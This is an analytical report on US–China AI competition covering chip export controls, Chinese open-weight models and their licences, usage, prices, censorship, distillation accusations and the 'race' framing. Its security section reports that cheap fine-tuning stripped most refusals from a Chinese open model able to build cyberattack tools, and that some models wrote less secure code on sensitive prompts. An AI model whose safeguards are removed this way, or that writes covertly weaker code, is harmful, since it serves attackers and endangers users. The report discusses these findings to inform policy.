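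The controls also act slowly. Labs use a cluster for several years, so chips bought before the October 2023 rule were still training models long after it. A lag measured in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of what that rule did. The government has also closed some gaps while opening others, so no single date separates a period with controls from one without them.

Evidence about the steps between a rule and a model is more useful:

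| Premise | Findings that would count for the controls | Findings that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models need compute | Chinese labs that gain chips soon train larger and better models | A lab matches the newest American models with a small fraction of their compute |
| China cannot soon replace the chips | Chinese memory output and SMIC's yields stay low | Labs choose Chinese chips for frontier training when they could have Nvidia's |
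| The rules bind | Chips and rentals cost much more in China than elsewhere | The price difference disappears while the rules stay in force |
| The delay is worth its cost | The United States puts the extra months to a use that can be named | Retaliation does more damage than the delay prevents, or third countries turn to Huawei |

The best test of whether export controls slow China would be to compare Chinese companies with one another. ByteDance has rented large clusters abroad, while other companies depend more on chips at home. If the companies with foreign clusters lose ground to the rest after February 2027, when data centres need licences to keep serving them, access to those chips must have mattered. If nothing changes, either compute matters less than supporters of the controls think or companies are getting around the rule. Cluster rental prices in Malaysia and Singapore should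 help show which, since they ought to fall if Chinese customers leave.

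## Open-weight models as a Chinese strength

Chinese labs lack the chips to serve everyone who wants their models, and publishing the weights lets companies with more chips serve those users. Most of the leading Chinese labs have published the weights of their best models, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep theirs closed. Foreign companies, including some well-known American ones, now build products on Chinese weights, often without paying the lab that trained them.

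### Open source, open weight and closed

Software is open source if anyone may read, use, change and share its code for any purpose. The term fits language models badly because they consist of more than code. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026), an analyst at the congressional US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, calls a model fully open-source only if its maker releases the weights, code and training data. Most Chinese labs publish no training data, so outsiders can run and change their models but can't rebuild them or check what they were trained on.

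Licences differ too. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows almost any use. For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI wrote its own licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the model free of charge but sets conditions for large businesses:

| Who uses Kimi K3, and how | What the licence requires |
|---|---|
| A bank that runs it only for its own staff | No payment or display |
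| A university that changes it and publishes the result | Keep the copyright notice |
| A company whose product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display "Kimi K3" prominently in the product |
| A cloud company with over $20 million in yearly revenue that sells access to models | Sign an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |
| A company that buys access from Moonshot or a certified partner | No separate agreement or display |

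The $20 million limit for cloud companies applies to the whole corporate group's revenue, not just its revenue from K3. The newsletter Interconnected called the limit "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. By comparison, Meta's licence for Llama 2 required a separate agreement only from companies with over 700 million monthly users.

K3 is open-weight but not open source, because Moonshot's licence singles out hosting and, by the usual definition, an open-source licence may not discriminate against a line of business. Moonshot's licence for K2 had only required large products to display the model's name. Even that prompted Maffulli (2025) to post *A new kind of badgeware license?* to an open-source mailing list. Badgeware is software that users must label with its maker's name. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight",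 although Beijing's city government advertised it as open source.

### Why Chinese labs publish their weights

Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed. According to Interconnected, it attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later models. Foreign programmers gradually adopted these models, and by July 2026 K3 was on the front page of the New York Times. Luong adds that a widely downloaded model helps a new lab recruit staff, raise money and find customers.

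Publishing the weights also eases the chip shortage that made Moonshot turn away subscribers after K3's launch. On the day of the release, seven providers were selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter. Under the new licence, Moonshot can ask them for a share of their revenue. Some of the providers' customers would never have bought from Moonshot directly, because they refuse to send sensitive data to a server that a Chinese company controls.

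A lab whose model is second-best also gives up less by releasing its weights. Few customers will pay top prices for a closed model when a better one is available, but a free model can win users from expensive rivals.

The Chinese state has encouraged open-source AI. The State Council promoted open-source platforms in its 2017 AI plan, and its "AI+" policy of August 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have spent millions on open-source AI. *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee, calls open weights a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. It quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommended combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

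The quotation shows what some people close to the state hope for, but it is weak evidence of why the labs release open models. Moonshot opened its models after a closed one failed, and Alibaba has closed some of its best models while official policy still favoured openness. The labs seem to follow their own commercial interests, which for most of them have so far matched state policy.

### Whether American controls helped to produce the open models

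*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) argues that American restrictions may have encouraged the open models that now compete with American ones. A company that cannot count on foreign chips or services has more reason to want a model it can copy, adapt and run itself. When Huawei lost access to parts of Google's Android system, it similarly developed an open operating system, OpenHarmony.

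Jin and colleagues' main evidence comes from GitHub, a code-sharing website. They counted forks, copies that programmers make of a project in order to change it, around major US policy announcements. Language-model projects associated with China each gained 0.143 more forks a week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The difference amounts to one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks, and it was largest around the export controls that directly cut access to chips. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them cheaply.

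Timing alone cannot show whether the October 2022 controls drew Chinese programmers to open models. The release of ChatGPT, which was unavailable in China, and the leak of Llama's weights both followed within months, and either would have had the same effect. Both governments had also supported open-source AI before the controls. Jin and colleagues therefore describe an association and do not claim causation.

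Moonshot's case supports a weaker version of the argument, that a chip shortage gives a lab one more reason to let others host its models. Export controls can't be the whole explanation, since Meta published Llama without a chip shortage.

### The "two loops"

Luong argues that open models help China through two feedback loops. In the first, labs publish models, developers adapt them, and other labs build on the results. ByteDance, for example, made a video-captioning model from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In late 2025, ByteDance's model was the most downloaded of the Hugging Face models with more than three billion weights. Jin and colleagues found that the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official models of the same size, especially among small models.

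The second loop involves factories, warehouses and robots. Cheap models help companies automate their work, the work produces data that aren't on the web, and developers use the data to improve the models. Luong gives the example of a factory in Guangdong that used camera data to improve its quality checks, which cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than $140,000 a year. Small models like this don't need the most advanced chips, so US export controls hardly affect them. Luong concludes that Washington may be restricting the wrong part of the competition.

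The first loop is well documented, but it also benefits American developers, who can download the same adapted models. Cursor, for example, has built products on Moonshot's models. The second loop is mostly a forecast. A lab receives no data from downloaded copies of its model, so a factory's data improve the next model only if the factory shares them. Luong reports that Chinese data law restricts sharing, and that a co-founder of Z.ai has called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered".

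### What Chinese labs keep closed

Alibaba has offered its most advanced Qwen models only through its own cloud, which brings in revenue and gets customers used to its other services. ByteDance also keeps its main Doubao models closed. Moonshot now publishes each new model's weights after a short period as the model's only seller, which lasted 11 days for K3 and 12 days for K3.1 Pro.

The Chinese blog Old Zhang's AI Learning describes a three-level market of closed flagship models, models with restricted licences, and free models of lower quality. It explains that labs spend heavily on training models that cloud companies then resell at low margins, and that poor hosting damages the reputation of a model's maker.

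The Chinese government might close more models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported on 8 July that officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Moonshot nevertheless published K3 that month and K3.1 Pro in November. Between the two releases, the state still publicly favoured openness, and President Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

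### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model site over the year before the House report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Download counts don't measure how much a model is used. Automated systems may download the same file many times, while a company can download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers. The figure also excludes closed models, which make up most of what the American labs sell.

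Developers had shared more than 100,000 adapted versions of Qwen on Hugging Face by the end of 2025, more than of any other model family. These versions are better evidence of real work, because someone had to make each one. But such counts include copies that developers only compressed to save memory, and they miss versions that companies keep private.

Traffic on model marketplaces is a closer measure of actual use. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, reported in March 2026 that Chinese models dominated the rankings on OpenRouter, one such marketplace, and Xiaomi's models alone later handled almost a fifth of the text passing through it. But OpenRouter attracts programmers who compare prices and switch models easily. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and people don't need a marketplace to use ChatGPT or run a model on their own server. OpenRouter's rankings therefore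 probably exaggerate China's share of all AI use.

The House report gives more detail about three American companies:

- Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the original.
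- DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with at least $5,000 in computing and running costs.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures do not capture their use of Chinese models. The DoorDash number may be smaller than it sounds, since 25 families at $5,000 each come to only $125,000. The committees describe the three companies as illustrations, and three examples cannot show how common such use is. Luong cites an estimate that 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models, but it is a rough guess by a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

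American companies may also prefer not to advertise their use of Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at US companies often refer to these models in their papers, but US patents hardly mention them. Lawyers review patents more carefully than research papers, which may explain the difference.

### Prices

In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index, but K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. These are blended prices, which assume three input tokens for every output token. At K3's launch prices of $3 for input and $15 for output, the same calculation gives:

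(3 × $3 + $15) ÷ 4 = $6

K3 cost five times as much as K2.5 and more than GPT-5.2 had cost six months earlier. Moonshot later cut the price of K3.1 Pro to about $4. Chinese labs still undercut the best American models, but their strongest models are no longer extremely cheap.

Open weights do not guarantee price competition between hosts. Most of the providers selling K3 on OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot, perhaps because they owed it a share or because the model was expensive to run. Per-token prices can also mislead buyers, because some models use far more tokens than others for the same task.

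### Political censorship and values

Chinese regulations require AI services to uphold socialist values, and many Chinese models avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or repeat the official line on them. Users of an open-weight model can try to train it to stop doing this. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided. Most companies will not retrain a model for a customer-service assistant, where these subjects rarely come up.

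Chinese models give rather American answers to broader moral questions. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two sets of questions to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first has 36 questions about moral principles such as loyalty, equality and purity. The second has 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. They asked each model 20 times under each set of instructions, in English and in Chinese, and compared its average answers with those of thousands of people in the two countries.

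Haslett and colleagues scored how similar a model's answers were to a person's, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of answers and 0 means no relation. All the models answered both questionnaires more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made little difference.

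This is good evidence against the idea that Chinese models carry Chinese moral values abroad. It is of little use for judging censorship, because Haslett and colleagues left out the survey's questions about political regimes, which had no Chinese answers. A model can answer questions about divorce as a Californian would and still refuse to discuss Tiananmen. The study also tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

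### Security flaws and weak safeguards

The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This may be deliberate, but it could equally be a side effect of political training. Luong also cites a US government finding that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones.

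The committees acknowledge that running a model on American servers, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will reach China. It does not protect against faulty code. Security researchers with access to the weights can test a model as often as they like, but no one can yet read a large model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. This limitation also applies to American models, although their makers are easier to sue.

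The evidence on safeguards is stronger. In tests that the House report describes, Z.ai's newest open model at first refused about 95 percent of harmful requests. Further training, which cost an estimated $4,400, cut the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 percent. An American lab had found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also point to attacks on South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the hacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model.

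Open-weight models from any country have this weakness. It is also a poor reason to stop American companies from using Chinese models, because hackers could still download them. Developers have to take precautions before they publish a model, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, and Washington cannot order Chinese labs to do so.

### What Beijing can and cannot withdraw

The committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) also warns of dependence, arguing that wide use of Chinese models gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

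Beijing cannot cut off access to model weights that Chinese labs have already released. Washington can still deny those labs chips, because a chip cannot be copied like a file and Huawei cannot yet make enough of its own. If Beijing ordered Alibaba to cut off the United States, Airbnb's assistant would keep working, because Airbnb has the model files and runs them on American servers. Alibaba could not disable those copies, and new licence terms for later models would not change the terms of the old ones.

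Beijing could restrict foreign access to future models by forbidding labs to publish weights, as officials reportedly considered in July, or by stopping them from serving foreigners through their own apps. Users would keep the models they already had, but these would slowly become outdated. By Raschka's December figures, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one, so a complete withdrawal would set users of open models back by roughly that much. The setback would be larger if American companies also stopped publishing weights. A ban would also hurt the labs, since Moonshot, for example, earns more than half its revenue abroad.

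Replacing a Chinese model takes some work, but much less than removing equipment from thousands of telephone masts. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model inside a larger system, though it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Finding the models may be harder than replacing them, because developers can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

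The K3 licence gives Moonshot, and so Beijing, a little more power to cut off access to the model. A large cloud company needs Moonshot's agreement to sell access, and Beijing could press Moonshot to end such agreements. But Interconnected points out that the same contracts give Washington leverage over Moonshot. Courts might treat a download as an exchange of information that the government can't forbid, but a contract is clearly a business transaction, which the Commerce Department could block on national security grounds or the government could prohibit through sanctions.

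Open-weight models give China influence more than control. Programmers get used to Chinese models and design their tools around them. A flaw in a popular model can spread to thousands of products, and Chinese intelligence might learn of it first. But China can't use these models to deny a rival something essential, as Washington can with chips, unless other suppliers leave the market.

### The American open-weight response

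The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) asks whether American companies have to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. In the latest independent ranking it reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The report makes 12 recommendations, including a national effort to build American open models and an "AI bill of materials" so that buyers know which models a product contains. It also proposes barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure.

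Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the investigation political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, but the point about costs is fair as long as American alternatives are worse or more expensive. Banning Chinese models in power stations would cost far less than banning them in customer-service assistants, and would address more of the danger.

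The US Department of Energy has started a Genesis Open Models Initiative for scientific research, and Nvidia and other companies have argued that American leadership depends partly on open models. Nvidia, Meta and Amazon can afford to publish weights because they make most of their money elsewhere, while OpenAI and Anthropic have much more to lose by giving away their best models.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, less than two weeks after the House report. The text-only model has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), the model's licence is generous but not open source, and Artificial Analysis placed it nine points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

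Amazon (2026) published a more favourable comparison. K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of nine public benchmarks, while Ergo won all three of Amazon's private tests. On the private test of software engineering, the scores were:

| Model | Weights | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 80.8 |
| Ergo | Open | 65.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 58.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 44.3 |

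Both open models are well behind the closed ones on Amazon's tests, although both beat Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a public software benchmark. Tuning to public benchmarks may again be part of the reason, but Amazon's tests may also suit a model that Amazon built for its own kind of work.

Ergo also cost slightly less than K3.1 Pro on the private test, at $1.41 per task compared with $1.58, and took about two-thirds as long. That removes one of the main reasons for an American company to choose a Chinese model, at least for programming. But Amazon designed Ergo to run best on its own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as unsure how easily customers could run it elsewhere at first. Companies will also want to know whether Amazon will keep publishing weights. Meta was once the main American supplier of open-weight models, and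 developers who had built on Llama turned to Qwen when Llama's successors fell behind.

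## Distillation: how much of the gap is closed by copying outputs

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell their models' outputs but not the models themselves, and Chinese labs have trained on those outputs. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

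### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the term "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In their method, a student model learns from all the probabilities that a teacher model calculates. Suppose the teacher calculates that the next word after "The capital of Australia is" has a 90 percent chance of being Canberra, 8 percent Sydney and 2 percent Melbourne. The finished text contains only "Canberra". A student that also gets the probabilities learns that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

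The teacher computes a score s for each possible token and turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = e^(s_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j e^(s_j ÷ T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it to 2 changes the 90, 8 and 2 percent to about 69, 21 and 10, so the unlikely tokens count for more in training. The student then minimises a loss with two parts, which *Knowledge Distillation for Singing Voice Detection* (2020) writes out in full:

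L = (1 − λ) × CE + λ × T² × KL(q, p)

CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the student gives the correct token a high probability. KL(q, p) = Σ q_i × ln(q_i ÷ p_i) measures how far the student's probabilities p are from the teacher's q, both at temperature T, and is zero when they match. λ sets the balance between the two parts. The factor T² offsets the weaker effect that the second part has on the weights at higher temperatures.

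A closed model's customers get text without the full probabilities, so a rival has to use a simpler loss:

L = −Σ_t ln p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here x is the prompt and y_1, y_2, ... are the tokens of the teacher's answer. This is the same calculation as in pretraining, with the teacher's answers in place of web pages. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo 3 models, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better name for this kind of distillation. Text can pass on answers, style and any reasoning the teacher writes out. A lab can also have the teacher grade its student's attempts.

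### What the student misses

A student model learns only from the cases its developers ask the teacher about. If one prompt in 100,000 concerns a rare software fault, a million examples include only about ten on that fault. Long tasks are hard for a different reason, which is that the teacher's examples rarely show how to recover from the student's own mistakes. Suppose the teacher gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, the student does so 99 percent of the time, and any error fails the task. The teacher then completes 99.5 percent of five-step tasks and the student 95 percent. On 100-step tasks, the figures are 90 and 37 percent.

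Small students also lose more on hard questions than on easy ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with four of the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on its answers (scores in percent):

| Model | Active weights | MATH | AIME | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 94.3 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
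| Qwen student | 14 billion | 93.9 | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 92.8 | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 28.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student lost 13 points on MATH, the easier of the two mathematics tests, and 51 on AIME.

Distillation differs from stealing weights, which would give a rival the entire model without any training, and from learning from published papers, which describe methods but leave the other lab to do the training itself. None of the accusations described below involves stolen weights. Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and a distilled model can sometimes outperform the one it learned from. Lambert writes that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

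### The accusations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' reasoning when R1 came out in January 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of this. Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

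The American labs gave more detail in February 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo about DeepSeek, and Google reported attempts to copy Gemini's reasoning, which it attributed to private companies, according to Fox News. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three Chinese labs. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that had run from 22 April to 5 June (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

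| Accuser and date | Accused | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2026 | Unnamed companies | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | About 24,000 for all three labs | Over 150,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | (as above) | Over 3.4 million |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | (as above) | Over 13 million |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million |

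DeepSeek, the best-known of the three labs Anthropic named in February, accounted for less than 1 percent of their exchanges. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the underlying records, and it competes with all four companies.

On 16 April the House committee held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan testified that the campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese labs' progress. A week later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. In July, Kratsios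 accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

The broadest accusation came on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI on Chinese distillation campaigns. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

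Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, among other models, to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three models was public. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, although GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. These errors do not refute the main charge, which the companies' own records partly support, but they are a reason for caution about the advisory's other claims.

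The claim about Kimi K3 is the most doubtful. Fable 5 was public for three days in June and again from 1 July, and K3 launched in mid-July. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that training a frontier model in 15 days was "Guinness World Record stuff". Xian left out the days in June, and a lab could use two and a half weeks to collect examples for late fine-tuning. But Fable 5 could hardly have shaped the whole model. Lambert concluded in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher for K3.

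### China's replies and the law

China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In private talks in Chengdu in July, however, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment, a US official told Reuters.

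The ministry is right that the technique is common. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American lab Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model. This was lawful, though, because Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5 for others to use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed out the irony that Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data without asking permission. Neither Anthropic's own conduct nor how common the technique is excuses the use of fraudulent accounts.

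Distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict by contract the use of their outputs to train competing models, but experts quoted by Shen noted that a model's output has no copyright. US trade-secret law might apply, although Just Security calls it an open question whether answers sold to the public can be trade secrets. A charge of unauthorised computer access may fit better where people used false credentials, but American prosecutors could rarely bring defendants from China to trial.

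Current export controls do not cover large-scale distillation either (Osmonbekov, 2026). The Commerce Department could still put the labs on its Entity List, which requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company threatens US security or foreign policy. Listing them might achieve little by itself. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 for helping China's military, and 17 months later it released GLM-5.2. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions, which would go further.

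### Whether copying is the main reason

Chinese developers distil American models, and some have published papers about it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o similarly to train smaller models. These papers do not show how much distillation contributed to the performance of the best Chinese models.

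The amounts Anthropic reported are large enough to matter. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The comparable fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible, which may understate it a little. On the same assumption, its share is 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, and Epoch AI says about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. But in some of its exchanges, DeepSeek only asked Claude to grade answers.

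Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a lab get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The formula for delay from the section on export controls can put this in proportion. Given the sevenfold American lead in compute and 4.5-fold yearly growth in training runs, Chinese labs must be making up a factor of:

7 ÷ 4.5^(6 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.3 (for a six-month lag)

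7 ÷ 4.5^(3 ÷ 12) ≈ 4.8 (for a three-month lag)

A several-fold saving could, in theory, account for nearly all of that, so the American claim is not absurd. But American labs also train on outputs from their own best models, including unreleased ones, so distillation narrows the gap only to the extent that it helps Chinese labs more than American ones.

Distillation also cannot explain some of what those labs have done. Claude's answers contain no instructions for building DeepSeek's mixture of experts or the attention design that Moonshot developed to process long texts efficiently. R1-Zero learned to reason by trial and error, without examples to imitate. This kind of reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts, which another model's outputs cannot replace, and generating those attempts takes most of the computation. Lambert therefore thinks distillation is becoming less important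 as labs do more reinforcement learning. He thinks it is most useful when a lab enters a new field and needs good first examples.

Epoch's index gives little support to the theory that copying outputs is the main reason Chinese models are close behind American ones. China's lag on the index did not fall steadily after late 2024, when the agencies say the copying campaigns began. This evidence is not conclusive, because copying may have offset the effect of a growing chip shortage.

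Uneven test results also have more than one possible explanation. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 does worse at hacking than at general tasks because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking answers, leaving nothing to copy. That is plausible for K3, but GLM-5.2, from another accused lab, was only about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

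Distillation is probably a substantial cause of Chinese progress, especially in programming and agent work, but the public evidence does not show that it is the main one.

### Attempts to cut it off

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It has also built systems to detect suspicious usage patterns, tightened its checks on certain accounts and shared information with other labs. So far the results are poor. The alleged Alibaba campaign began two months after Anthropic announced these measures and involved about 1.7 times as many exchanges as the three earlier campaigns combined.

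The security agencies advise labs to change their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, which would make the answers less useful for training. A lab that suspects the wrong customer would be selling worse answers to an innocent one. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences look effective at first but fail once the model trained on the answers has had further training.

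Cutting off distillation completely, if that were possible, would probably increase the lag, but only by a limited amount. Assuming distillation reduces the compute Chinese labs need by a net factor of 1.5 to 2, the same formula implies that losing it would add 3 to 5.5 months. The real effect should be smaller, because the labs could still learn from open-weight models, the best of which were about three months behind the closed ones in December 2026. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from.

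Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a "temporary setback" that would hurt independent labs most, since companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also expects no massive harm. Any damage should appear first in new fields such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead and good examples are scarce.

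Lambert thinks it is almost impossible for labs to block distillation completely while they sell access to their best models. They could offer these models only in their own apps or only to selected customers, but they would then lose much of the business that pays for the next model.

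## Is it a race, and what would winning mean?

American officials often defend chip controls and light regulation by saying that the United States is in a race with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Whether "race" is the right word depends on what each side is trying to achieve and what the first to achieve it would gain.

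### Rivalry, competition, race and arms race

A rivalry is a lasting relationship in which two states treat each other as threats on many issues. The United States and China were rivals before ChatGPT. Competition is a narrower term for several parties wanting something they cannot all have in full, such as customers, engineers or chips. OpenAI competes in this sense with both Moonshot and Anthropic.

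A race is a competition with a shared finish line and a prize for reaching it first. The race to the Moon had both, and a Soviet landing a year after the American one would have earned far less prestige. An arms race, despite its name, usually has no finish line. Two states build up their forces in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914, and can continue for as long as they can afford to.

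The contest between labs has no obvious finish line. Kimi K3.1 Pro held second place on Artificial Analysis's index for only a few days, and the contest continued after it lost that place. So people who speak of a race usually have a later event in mind, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

### What the two governments say they want

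The Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race* and said its aim was global dominance in AI. The plan is more about keeping a dominant position than reaching a particular milestone first. The administration argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. Its measures fall under three headings: faster innovation, mainly through less regulation; more data centres and electricity; and exports of American AI to allies, with tighter controls on chips for adversaries. It also complained that large American organisations were adopting AI too slowly.

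Trump's later orders serve different goals. One, issued with the plan, promotes exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The following month he issued an order against state AI laws. But the June 2026 order set up government access to new models before release, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of putting speed above everything else.

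The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, made the clearest call for a race with a finish line in 2024, when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress has not created such a program.

China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan promotes AI in six fields, including science, industry, consumer goods and government, and targets over 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. Officials have a lot of room to decide what counts toward these targets, so they could meet them without making the economy much more productive.

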